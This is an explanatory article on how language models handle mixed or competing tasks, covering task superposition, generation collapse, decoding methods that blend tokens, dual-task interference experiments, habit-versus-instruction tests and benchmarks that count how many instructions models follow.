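# How language models run several tasks at once and choose between competing tasks, and how interventions can probe this

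## What counts as a task, and three ways a model can have several

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. The same network can translate a word, add two numbers or name the capital of a country. Only the prompt, the text that a user supplies, changes between these tasks. Prompts often leave room for more than one task. A few examples may fit two different rules, or a prompt may mix examples of several tasks. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model works on several tasks at once or settles on one, and what form a task takes inside the network. They study models' answers, train small models on data they control, and alter the internal states of larger models while those models are running.

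### From a prompt to a prediction

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on prompts such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a competent model puts most of the probability on "Tokyo". One such run of the network is called a forward pass. To produce a longer text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, so a hundred-token reply ordinarily takes a hundred forward passes.

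Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts with a vector, a list of numbers, for the token at each position. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds its result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at a position the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no computing itself, but later layers can use whatever an earlier layer added. That addition stays in place unless some layer removes it. In large models the vector can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so it can hold several pieces of information at once.

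Two kinds of component add to the vector, feed-forward blocks and attention heads. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. An attention head copies information between positions. It assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current vector. The heads in a layer work in parallel and independently. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that Yang and colleagues use for their main results, has 1,024 heads in total.

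The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position, which in the example is the colon after "Japan". This vector initially represents little more than the colon itself. Attention heads must bring in any information about Japan, or about the earlier pairs being countries and their capitals.

After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, its logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

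P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

A lead of 1 in logits makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and a lead of 5 makes it about 150 times as probable. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that the final vector is a sum, so each logit is also a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step), with one contribution from every head and feed-forward block. Some heads can raise the logit for "Tokyo" while others raise the logit for "Asia", and the softmax can give both tokens substantial probability.

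### Tasks, and why examples rarely settle them

The country prompt never mentions capitals. The model gets from the two pairs to "Tokyo" by in-context learning, which means performing a task that the prompt shows or describes without any change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Each worked pair in the prompt is a demonstration, and the final input, "Japan", is the query. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) uses "in-context learning" more broadly, to mean any use of earlier context that helps with later predictions, and treats learning from demonstrations as one special case.

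*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates recognising a task already learned in training from learning a new mapping from the demonstrations. Film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if the labels are shuffled. If the labels are arbitrary symbols instead, the model has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which kind of review. Naming capitals surely belongs with the recognisable tasks. A model trained on much of the internet would already have learned that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, so it needs the two examples only to select that fact from everything else it could produce about Japan.

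A task is a rule that maps an input to an output. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives each task t its own function f_t, so the right output for an input x is f_t(x). The user knows which t is meant, but the model has to infer it from evidence such as demonstrations or a description. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) stresses how much descriptions differ in what they leave open. For example, "write this report as an accountant" leaves nearly everything open, while a step-by-step workflow leaves very little open.

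This definition suits tasks with one right answer better than tasks like report-writing, which is one reason most of the experiments use short answers. It also ignores the method used to compute the output. For lists of two numbers, "take the first" and "drop the last" are the same function and so the same task, although a network might compute them in quite different ways.

Demonstrations fit more than one rule. Suppose a prompt shows that [2,5] gives 2 and [4,3] gives 4. Both "take the first number" and "take the even number" fit these examples. To find out which rule a model has followed, an experimenter needs a query such as [1,6], where the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 6. The query [6,1] would not work, because both rules give 6.

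A further demonstration can help. If [3,4] gives 4, the rule cannot be "take the first number". But "take the power of two" still fits every demonstration, since 2 and 4 are powers of two and 3 and 5 are not. For the query [1,6] it gives 1, because 1 is two to the power zero. Hardly anyone would think of this rule. Yang and colleagues, from whom the number lists come, call their clear prompts unambiguous "at least to an average human", and the qualification is needed because any finite set of demonstrations fits infinitely many rules. A prompt is clear when only one of those rules is at all likely, given what the reader or the model expects people to mean.

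How many demonstrations it takes to tell two tasks apart depends on how the demonstrations are built. If every list holds one even and one odd number in random order, the chance that all the demonstrations fit both "first" and "even" is one in two with one demonstration, one in four with two, and about one in a thousand with ten. If the even number always comes first, demonstrations can never separate the two rules. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) uses this to set a standard for performance. Its prompts contain up to twenty examples whose labels depend on one of several features, and it compares people and models with an ideal learner that guesses at chance until the examples identify the feature and then makes no mistakes.

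Prompts can also be ambiguous by accident. Yang and colleagues found the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" in a dataset for testing whether models can name a product's producer. The Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its producer and its country. The Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, is a Dodge, but the model answered "America". That is an error according to the dataset's answer key, but it is a correct answer to the task of naming a product's country, which the Hwasong-6 demonstration also supports.

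Other experimenters create such cases on purpose. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gives models demonstrations in which two features predict the label equally well, then tests them on inputs where the features predict different labels, such as a positive restaurant review when the label could depend on either the sentiment or the subject. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) hides one decisive demonstration among ambiguous ones. In one setting, the rule is to pick either the character at a fixed place in a string or the character that differs from the rest, and only the decisive demonstration shows which. The choice of rule can greatly affect the score. On number lists, Yang and colleagues' model picked the even number for 94% of clear prompts and for none of the ambiguous ones.

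### Three senses of "several tasks at once"

Researchers use this phrase for quite different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The sense closest to the ambiguous prompts above is that the model spreads its next-token probabilities over the answers to different tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which some demonstrations follow a country's name with its capital, some with its continent, and some with the name again in capital letters. Each prompt had twenty demonstrations of each task, in random order, followed by one more country with no hint of which task to apply. They call it task superposition when a single forward pass gives substantial probability to the correct answers for several tasks. They distinguish this from feature superposition, an older term for a network representing several concepts in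 a single neuron. The software still picks only one token, so a reader of the reply sees only one task performed. To find the others, an experimenter has to look at the probabilities or sample many replies.

In task superposition, a forward pass that gives high probability to both "Tokyo" and "Asia" must have found both answers. But it may not represent the two tasks separately. A single blended state that favours both capitals and continents could have the same effect on the output, so we can't distinguish the two cases from probabilities alone.

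A composite task involves several steps but only one answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the company's model Claude completes with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can work out the number of legs, and it does both within one forward pass. Because the steps depend on each other rather than compete, an experimenter will look for an intermediate result, whereas in task superposition they would look for rival answers.

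The two can occur together. Another of Xiong and colleagues' prompts mixes sums answered in digits with sums answered in English, French or Spanish words, and ends with "91 + 83". The model spreads its probability over the answers to these four tasks. To produce the French answer, it has to add the numbers and then put the result into French.

By "several tasks", chatbot users probably mean a prompt that states several jobs, which the model does over the course of a longer response. The benchmark in *Multi-Task Inference* (2024) consists of such prompts, some with sub-tasks to do in sequence and some with separate parts. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) places several requirements on a single text, for example exactly two bullet points, at least two placeholders in square brackets, and no use of the words "reason" or "review".

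A response of this kind takes hundreds of forward passes, and at each one the model can use everything it has written so far. It can therefore deal with the bullet points now and the placeholders later. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do this explicitly. *When Instructions Multiply* describes a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 goes through the instructions one by one and plans the response before starting it. Success on ten instructions therefore does not show that any single pass handled more than one task, and failure does not show that a single pass cannot handle several, since a model may lose track of an instruction over a long text for reasons unrelated to the capacity of one pass.

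### Levels of abstraction, and how to get at them

Even when there is a single task and a single correct answer, it is unclear what the network represented. Suppose the prompt had been "Japan: Tokyo; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The model could answer by finding the earlier "Japan:" and copying the token that came after it, without using the idea of a capital. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that continue repeated patterns this way in models with only two layers, and called them induction heads.

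"Tokyo" does not appear in the original prompt, so the model cannot produce it by copying alone. It has to apply a function, from country to capital, to a new input. That function might still be tied to the format, with one internal state for "lists of pairs with capitals on the right" and an unrelated one for the sentence "The capital city of Japan is". At the most abstract level, a single state would represent the question of which city is the capital, regardless of wording or format.

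Neither correct answers nor differences in accuracy show which of these is happening. Two separate routes can both lead to "Tokyo". Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving the opposites of the same set of words could vary fourfold with the style and wording of the prompt. The model might have different representations for different wordings, or one representation that some wordings activate only weakly.

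Interventions can help test whether an internal state carries a task. The experimenter overwrites one state during a forward pass, leaves everything else alone, and sees how the output changes. When Anthropic replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four prompts, Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. That experiment changed the country in each question. To study tasks, an experimenter would instead keep the country and change the state thought to carry the question. If a model about to answer "Tokyo" then answers "yen", that is some evidence that the state carried the question.

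## What models answer when a prompt mixes examples of different tasks

The most direct behavioural test is to put examples of several tasks into one prompt and measure how much probability the model gives to each task's answer. Xiong and colleagues ran this test on four sets of tasks with GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B.

| Input | Tasks | Right answers to an example query |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers to add | Answer in digits, English, French or Spanish | 91 + 83: 174, one hundred and seventy-four, cent soixante-quatorze, ciento setenta y cuatro |
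| A country | Name the capital, name the continent, or put the country's name in capital letters | Japan: Tokyo, Asia, JAPAN |
| Two numbers joined by "@" | Copy the first, copy the second, or add them | 25@37: 25, 37, 62 |
| A word | Give the first or last letter, in lower or upper case | table: t, e, T, E |

Each prompt contained 20 examples of each task before the query, for a total of 60 examples in sets of three tasks and 80 in sets of four. There were 100 prompts for each set. A model that matched the mix of examples exactly would give each task's right answer a probability of a third with three tasks or a quarter with four.

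### Which tasks the models performed

In all four sets, all three models gave a non-negligible median probability to the answers of at least two tasks. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since Xiong and colleagues set no threshold for "non-negligible" and two of the sets have four tasks.

The split was often uneven. On the addition set, Llama-3 favoured digits and Qwen-1.5 favoured English words, while GPT-3.5 had no strong preference. On the country set, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured capitals. Every task had the same number of examples, so these preferences came from the models, not from the proportions in the prompt.

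All three models gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word, whether uppercase or lowercase, and a good deal to wrong outputs. A likely reason is that a common word enters the network as a single token, which doesn't show its spelling. Without a test of last letters on their own, it's hard to know whether mixing the tasks contributed to the failure. On the copying and adding set, the models gave very little probability to wrong outputs.

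Mixing examples can also hurt performance when the query has one intended task. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) mixed examples of simple tasks, such as swapping two words, with examples of two simple tasks combined, such as swapping the words and capitalising them. Adding more of the simple examples made models worse at queries that required the combined task.

### One prompt in numbers

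For "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the four right answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. If these follow the order in which Xiong and colleagues list the tasks, they belong to digits, English, French and Spanish. An even split would have been 0.25 each. To measure how far a model is from the mix in the prompt, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities P and the tasks' shares of the examples D:

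KL(P‖D) = sum over answers x of P(x) × log(P(x) / D(x))

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. The four terms are 0.38, −0.08, −0.09 and −0.03, which add up to about 0.18. A perfect match would give 0, and a model that put all its probability on one answer would get log 4, or about 1.39. So Llama-3 was much closer to an even split than to a single choice, even though one answer received twice an even share.

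The four probabilities add up to 0.98, and the remaining 0.02 went to other outputs. Those outputs have no share of the examples, so D is zero for them and including them would make the formula give infinity. The sum has to leave them out, but this can make a bad result look good. A model that gave each of the four right answers a probability of 0.1 and the remaining 0.6 to other outputs would score −0.37, which is lower than the 0 for a perfect match. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to one avoids the problem, and for "91 + 83" it gives 0.20.

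### Larger and newer models

Xiong and colleagues tested whether size matters, using Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The input was a two-digit number, and the six tasks were to copy it, negate it, add one, subtract one, double it and square it. For 37, the answers are 37, −37, 38, 36, 74 and 1369. Each prompt had 60 examples, mixed in one of three ways. In the first, all six tasks had equal shares. In the second, adding one made up half of the examples and each other task made up a tenth. In the third, three tasks made up a quarter each and the other three made up a twelfth each.

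Besides the KL divergence, they measured r, the number of tasks whose right answers were among the model's K most probable outputs, where K is the number of tasks in the prompt. Suppose a prompt mixes six tasks, and the model's six most probable outputs for 37 are 38, 37, 36, 39, 74 and 47. These include the right answers to four of the tasks, so r would be 4.

Larger models had higher r, apart from a small dip at 4 billion weights in the version where half of the examples added one. The largest models also had lower KL divergence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that larger models can solve more tasks in parallel and match the mix of examples better.

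The evidence that larger models run more tasks in parallel is not very strong. r depends only on rank, so the sixth output counts even if its probability is tiny. Three of the six right answers are the query itself or the numbers next to it, which a model might well rank highly with only a vague idea of what to do. A larger model is also probably better at squaring a number even when that is the only task, so r could rise because of better arithmetic.

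The larger models may have matched the mix of tasks better than the smaller ones, but they were still far from an even split. In the paper's plot for equal shares of six tasks, the lowest average divergence is about 1.5 nats. A model that gave all the probability to one task would get log 6, or about 1.8. By the paper's formula, 1.5 nats means that a single task typically received around nine-tenths of the probability or more.

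These models are old, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The experiment would need some changes, because many current models write out their reasoning before answering, so their first token is not part of the answer.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) tested a related question, whether models can match a distribution when asked to. Its prompts state the probabilities of up to six answers, for instance through the proportions of coloured balls in an urn, and ask for one random draw. The paper measured the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to give the right distribution. Even at the best of four settings for output randomness, the distance was 0.25 on each of two tasks. Training reduced it to 0.04 and 0.03. For comparison, Llama-3's distance from an even split on "91 + 83" was 0.29.

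In a variant closer to mixed examples, the prompt left out the probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the context, such as the balls in the urn. Training removed 56% to 69% of the excess distance in this variant, compared with 80% to 92% when the prompt stated the probabilities. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) helped 12 models from four families match intended distributions, though it sometimes made their arithmetic worse.

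So a poor match in an ordinary model does not show that the model cannot do better. The mismatch may not even be a mistake, because a prompt with 20 examples of each of four tasks contains no instruction to choose tasks at random in equal proportions, and always answering in digits would be reasonable.

### How much one forward pass has to compute

Xiong and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that a model can solve equations and translate text "at the same time". The measurements for the addition set do not support a claim this strong.

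Most of the answers in that set are several tokens long. To get the probability of "cent soixante-quatorze", the experimenters multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. When the model predicts "soixante", the text already includes "cent". At the first token, the model only needs to divide the probability among the openings of the four answers, roughly "174", "one", "cent" and "ciento".

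To give "cent" a high probability, the model only has to determine that the sum is between 100 and 199 and that the answer might be in French. It can work out the remaining 74 of 174 after "cent" is in the text, when French is the only language that matters. The figure of 0.11 therefore shows that the model could complete the French answer once it had started, but not that one forward pass computed the whole sum in four languages.

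Short answers such as "Tokyo" and "Asia" are better evidence, if each is a single token. The numbers joined by "@" could be stronger evidence still, because copying and adding differ so much. If 62 is a single token, a pass that favours both 25 and 62 as answers to "25@37" has both copied a number and done the addition.

Even so, a spread of probabilities is also what one would expect from a model that is unsure which task the user wants. Xiong and colleagues offer a simple formula that separates the two issues, though they call it an over-simplification:

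P(output | prompt) ≈ sum over tasks of P(task | prompt) × P(output | task, prompt)

The first factor is the model's uncertainty about the task, and the second is its answer if it were doing that task. An experimenter sees only the total. A model could be evenly split between four languages without having computed the complete answer in any of them. Xiong and colleagues prove that a transformer can be built to run several tasks in parallel and weight their outputs, but their proof doesn't show what a pretrained model does with this prompt.

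### Generation collapse

After the software picks the first token, the rest of the answer usually follows a single task. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse. They describe it as a loss of the model's ability to carry out several tasks and see it as the main obstacle to using task superposition in practice.

However, any mixture of tasks would behave in this way. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each task after a first token w is

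P(task | prompt, w) ∝ P(task | prompt) × P(w | task, prompt)

French had a probability of about 0.11 before the answer began. If the software picks "cent", only the French task could have produced that token, so the second factor is zero for the other three tasks and the probability of French rises from 0.11 to 1. The next token should then be "soixante", and continuing with "setenta" would be an error.

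Collapse does not show that the model dropped the other tasks internally, because the same output would appear if the residual stream still held the Spanish answer but the model gave that answer no weight in the output.

The formula also implies that a model should collapse to one task only once the text shows which task it is doing. Suppose a prompt mixes "add one" and "subtract one", with answers in English words, and the query is 37. The two answers, "thirty-eight" and "thirty-six", both begin with "thirty", so that token provides no evidence about the task, and a mixture would remain split between the tasks until the next number word. If a model committed to one task as soon as it had written "thirty", that would be a sign of collapse beyond what Bayes' rule predicts.

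A series of queries would provide another test. Suppose that each answer stays in the prompt and acts as a further example, and that the model always chooses between tasks A and B in proportion to their examples so far. It picks A with probability

n_A / (n_A + n_B)

and n_A then goes up by one if it picked A. Mathematicians know this process as a Pólya urn. Starting from 20 examples of each task, the long-run share of A is random but usually stays near a half, with a 95% chance of landing between about 0.35 and 0.65. A model that matched the proportions would thus keep switching between tasks from one query to the next, even though each individual answer followed only one. If a real model drifted towards a single task over many queries, Bayes' rule within an answer could not explain it. Xiong and colleagues mention collapse as a limitation and report no measurements of this kind.

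### Keeping several answers going

The obvious way to get all four answers to "91 + 83" is to start four copies of the text, each with the first token of a different answer, and let the model continue each copy. This works, but it needs a separate run for every answer. Several groups have tried to generate more than one continuation in a single run.

Xiong and colleagues point to *Superposed Decoding* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a method that generates several drafts with the compute normally needed for one. Normally, the token just picked enters the network as a vector called its embedding. With three drafts, the method instead feeds in a weighted average of the embeddings of each draft's latest token, giving more weight to more probable drafts. The network returns one set of next-token probabilities. The software extends each of the three drafts with each of the three most probable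 next tokens and keeps the best three of the nine candidates.

The network's single prediction does not show which next token belongs to which draft, so the method matches them using tables of how often sequences of two to six tokens occur in ordinary text. Applied to the addition prompt, the method would rely heavily on these tables to keep "soixante" with "cent" and "setenta" with "ciento".

Shen and colleagues found that the method worked for about ten tokens on Llama-2-7B, but its three drafts are often close variants of each other. In one example, all three say that the Titanic's fate "was sealed when it" struck or hit an iceberg. The researchers tested the method on web text and trivia questions, which don't require the model to keep different tasks apart.

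Later work on reasoning models suggests that a model given a blended input mostly follows a single continuation. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied Soft Thinking, a method that feeds the model a probability-weighted average of token embeddings at each reasoning step. For nearly a million steps, they compared the model's next prediction from this blend with its predictions from the most probable token alone and from the second most probable token alone. The blend's prediction was almost the same as the top token's and usually very different from the second token's.

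This might only mean that the blends were already lopsided. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found that a typical blend in QwQ-32B, one of the same models, was about as uneven as a 96 to 4 split between two tokens. But Wu and colleagues also built blends with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, from tokens that led to different continuations. They followed these through the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to show which tokens that state would make most likely. Both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, after which the weaker one faded and left the stronger one dominant.

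Here the model seems to drop one of its options, since both tokens were in the input and Bayes' rule doesn't justify ignoring the second. This may not happen before the first token of an answer, because ordinary training never includes a blend of two tokens but constantly rewards the model for spreading probability over several possible next tokens. Llama-3's split on "91 + 83" shows that a pretrained model can reach its last layer without settling on one answer.

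Training can change how models treat blends. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to solve puzzles about paths through a network, using continuous vectors in place of written reasoning. The vectors gave most weight to the correct next step and some weight to the alternatives. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of the puzzles with these vectors and 13.8% without them. When the researchers instead fine-tuned pretrained models, the vectors made almost no difference, because the models had learned to answer directly from the question.

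Two other methods train models to reason with blends. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) draws several tokens independently at each step and merges them into one input. The draws are usually the same token when the model gives that token most of the probability, and otherwise the input is a mixture. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) trains each vector to stand for a whole step of written reasoning. It proves that one such vector can hold all the paths a search is currently exploring, and its method beat both written reasoning and earlier continuous methods on two search benchmarks.

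These methods blend tokens, which may have little to do with tasks. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that many blends in Soft Thinking combine tokens with unrelated meanings, or just punctuation and formatting characters. For example, a blend of two kinds of bracket reflects uncertainty about syntax rather than a choice between lines of reasoning. They suspect that a model would need to hold several whole strategies at once for parallel exploration to be useful.

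## What models do with several stated jobs or conflicting instructions

A prompt that states its jobs outright has right and wrong answers, unlike one that gives a mix of examples. Experimenters can therefore measure how much one job interferes with another and see which of two incompatible instructions a model follows.

### Counting while doing a second job

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) uses counting as the first job. The model counts the identical items in a row, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas. Dai and Fan lengthened the row step by step to find what they call the model's counting capacity, the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. Accuracy usually stays near 100% up to that length and then collapses. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. In the 77 models tested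 with and without reasoning, the median change in capacity from reasoning was zero.

To add a second job, they put another problem before the row and asked for two numbers, the answer to the problem and then the count. The problem was one of three kinds. In a pointer chain, each entry identifies the next one to look up. The other two kinds give a row or a grid of digits and a rule for changing it, such as turning every 3 into a 7, and the model must work out how many 7s there would then be. The row and grid problems were 60% as large as the largest the model could handle without a second job.

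Extra text might lower the count even if it required no work, so Dai and Fan added two controls, a grid with its answer printed in the prompt and a passage of encyclopedia-style sentences with a multiple-choice question about a fact stated in it. The table gives the mean counting capacity over five runs and, in brackets, its ratio to the capacity for counting alone.

| Text before the row | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
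|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 95 |
| Grid with its answer printed | 324 (0.91) | 88 (0.93) |
| Reading passage and question | 367 (1.03) | 85 (0.90) |
| Pointer chain | 332 (0.93) | 63 (0.67) |
| Rule on a row | 387 (1.08) | 87 (0.92) |
| Rule on a grid | 291 (0.81) | 84 (0.89) |

Only the pointer chain's effect on Claude is clear. Claude's capacity was between 62 and 64 in all five runs, and it followed the chain correctly every time. Gemini's drop under the grid rule is less certain, because its capacity ranged from 250 to 350 across runs and the difference from the printed-answer control was not significant.

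Under the grid rule, Claude's count was about the same as in the controls, but it got only 65% of the grids right. Scoring only the count would not have shown this effect of the rule.

A single run of this experiment can be misleading. In the first run, the row rule seemed to cut Gemini's capacity by 36% and Claude's by 28%, but neither effect held across five runs. Extra text can also reduce capacity by itself. In Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, the two controls alone cut capacity to about half. Dai and Fan conclude that the evidence for a shared resource is limited, and that other kinds of interference between tasks would explain it as well.

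### Sums inside sentences

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, interleaved the words of a sentence with sums. One prompt begins "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model solves the sums and then answers a yes-or-no question about the sentence, in this case whether the bartender blended the cocktail.

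Half of the sentences describe something implausible, such as a cocktail blending a bartender. People under mental load tend to rely more on what makes sense and less on grammar, so they make more mistakes on implausible sentences. Emura and Sugawara looked for the same pattern in seven models. They compared the full task with two easier versions, one without sums and one with sums that the model had to ignore.

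GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to show the pattern, with a wider gap between plausible and implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums than when they had to ignore them, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout. In GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, the gap was generally about as wide when the models ignored the sums, so the broken-up text alone may explain the gap in those four.

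The researchers also tested people. Among the 14 who passed the same checks as the models, the gap was 2.5 percentage points without sums, 3.5 when they ignored the sums and 6.4 when they solved them. The sample was too small for a statistical test.

The analysis left out every trial in which the model got a sum wrong. This ensures that the model was doing both jobs, but it also removes any cases where the model understood the sentence and got the sum wrong as a result, much like when Claude kept its count while failing on the grids.

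### Two problems in one forward pass

Neither of these experiments shows how much a model can do in a single forward pass. In Emura and Sugawara's test, the model writes the results of the sums before it answers the question. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before giving its two numbers, and Claude Sonnet 5 typically used about 800 tokens of reasoning on the grid problems.

An older forum post, *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* by meemi and Olli Järviniemi, directly tested what the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 could do in a single pass. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces a token, but it might still be able to work on two problems in parallel. Meemi and Järviniemi fine-tuned the model to answer with just one number and compared its limit on one problem with its limit on two.

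In one set of problems, the prompt describes a series of additions and multiplications applied to someone's pile of rocks. GPT-3.5 learned to handle up to five operations. In a two-pile version, two people each have a pile and the model has to give the total. If it could work on both piles at once, it should handle about four operations per pile, leaving the fifth step to add the results. It managed three on one pile and one on the other, and possibly three and two with low accuracy.

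A second set used tables that map each number to another number. The model was almost always right when it had to look up one number in each of two tables and add the results, but it failed when it had to do two lookups in each table, despite several attempts at training. It did even worse on a third set, which used sequences where each number depends on the previous two.

The experimenters found no evidence that GPT-3.5 could do more steps in total when the work was split between two problems, though they call this result preliminary. Having to add the two results may be part of the difficulty, because the model can't start the addition until both are ready, and few layers may be left by then. Commenters on the post also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changed the model too little to teach it a new skill.

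Dai and Fan's 2026 study includes a test of three open-weight models that answered immediately, but that test doesn't settle the question either. The models solved at most 7% of the row and grid problems, so they were hardly doing a second job.

### Habit against instruction

Sometimes the competing task comes from habit rather than from the prompt. In the Stroop task, a classic psychology test, people see the name of a colour printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on a text version, in which a written label replaces the ink and the model has to give the label and ignore the word.

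The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and label matched to 55.5% when they differed. In earlier experiments, people's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. On the conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

Larger models did much better. On average across all the models, conflict reduced accuracy by 32 percentage points more than it did in people. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was 4 points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

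The errors may not come from habit. The Stroop task is hard for people because reading is automatic. In the text version both colours are words, so a model that mixes up which one to report would make the same mistakes. Items where the two colours match can't detect this error, because either word gives the right answer. The comparison with people is also loose, because no people were tested on the text version.

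*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) has a better control for habit. The test prompt defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must then give a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", and the habitual one is "hospital". The control prompt does the same with a word that has weak associations, such as "class". Both prompts have the same right and wrong answers, and differ only in how strong the redefined word's usual associations are.

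Wang measured the right answer's lead as log P(forest) − log P(hospital). In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the lead averaged 16.6 in the control prompts and was 8.0 with "doctor". A lead of 8.0 still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop. The familiar word reduced the average lead in all 11 models tested, by 1.3 to 2.7, which lowers the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by a factor of about 4 to 15.

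For three of the four kinds of redefinition, the effect was greater if the model more strongly preferred the habitual answer when given no definition. The exception was words defined as their opposites, such as "small means big".

Wang then applied activation patching to five models with 1 to 2 billion weights, using prompts of the "small means big" kind. Activation patching copies an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Wang copied states from the control prompt's run into the run with the familiar word at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word in the later question. Copying all three restored an average of 92% to 106% of the lost lead, depending on the model.

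The effect of patching the first and third positions is unsurprising. The two prompts contain different words there, so replacing those states, especially in early layers, is close to replacing the familiar word itself. The middle position is more informative because it contains "big" in both prompts. When Wang took only that state from a different item, recovery got worse in all 142 cases, and the average lead was lower than with no patching.

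Both kinds of patch lowered the logit of the habitual answer. The mismatched patch, which used the state from another item, also greatly lowered the logit of the right answer. So suppressing the habit is not enough, and the model also has to keep the new meaning. But the state from another item usually comes from a different word, so the patch may have failed simply because it brought in the wrong meaning.

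### How many instructions a model can follow

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of how well models follow many instructions. The model must write a business report that includes up to 500 given words, each counting as one instruction. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when given 500.

That figure is now out of date. In May 2026 Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that newer models included all 500 words in a rerun. Arize had to raise the number of required words into the thousands to find the models' limits. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to about 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly more than half at 2,000.

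Other kinds of instruction are far harder to combine. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that included an exact number of paragraphs, a banned letter and a range of word lengths. A program checked the responses. GPT-5.5 was the best of the models, but with seven constraints it satisfied all of them less than half of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer.

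The number of instructions alone is thus a poor measure of load, since the same model can include 5,000 required words and fail on seven constraints. A required word can go anywhere and, once written, places no further demands on the response, while an exact sentence count constrains the whole response. Vasileva found that as more constraints were added, constraints on structure lost reliability about twice as fast as constraints on words.

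The scoring matters too. If a model satisfies each constraint with probability p and its failures are independent, it satisfies all k of them with probability

p^k

A model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time would satisfy all seven only 48% of the time, even if the constraints didn't interfere with each other. Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were only weakly correlated, and concluded that most of the collapse comes from separate failures adding up rather than from interference between pairs of constraints.

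The formula doesn't fit the averages well. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 41% of individual constraints and satisfied all eight 5.7% of the time. If every model satisfied each constraint independently 41% of the time, it would satisfy all eight less than 0.1% of the time. Averaging over strong and weak models must explain some of the difference, but some models' failures also seem to cluster in the same responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, satisfied 42.1% of all constraints and passed 39.4% of all prompts. It also put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time, so the program may often have scored its working along with its answer.

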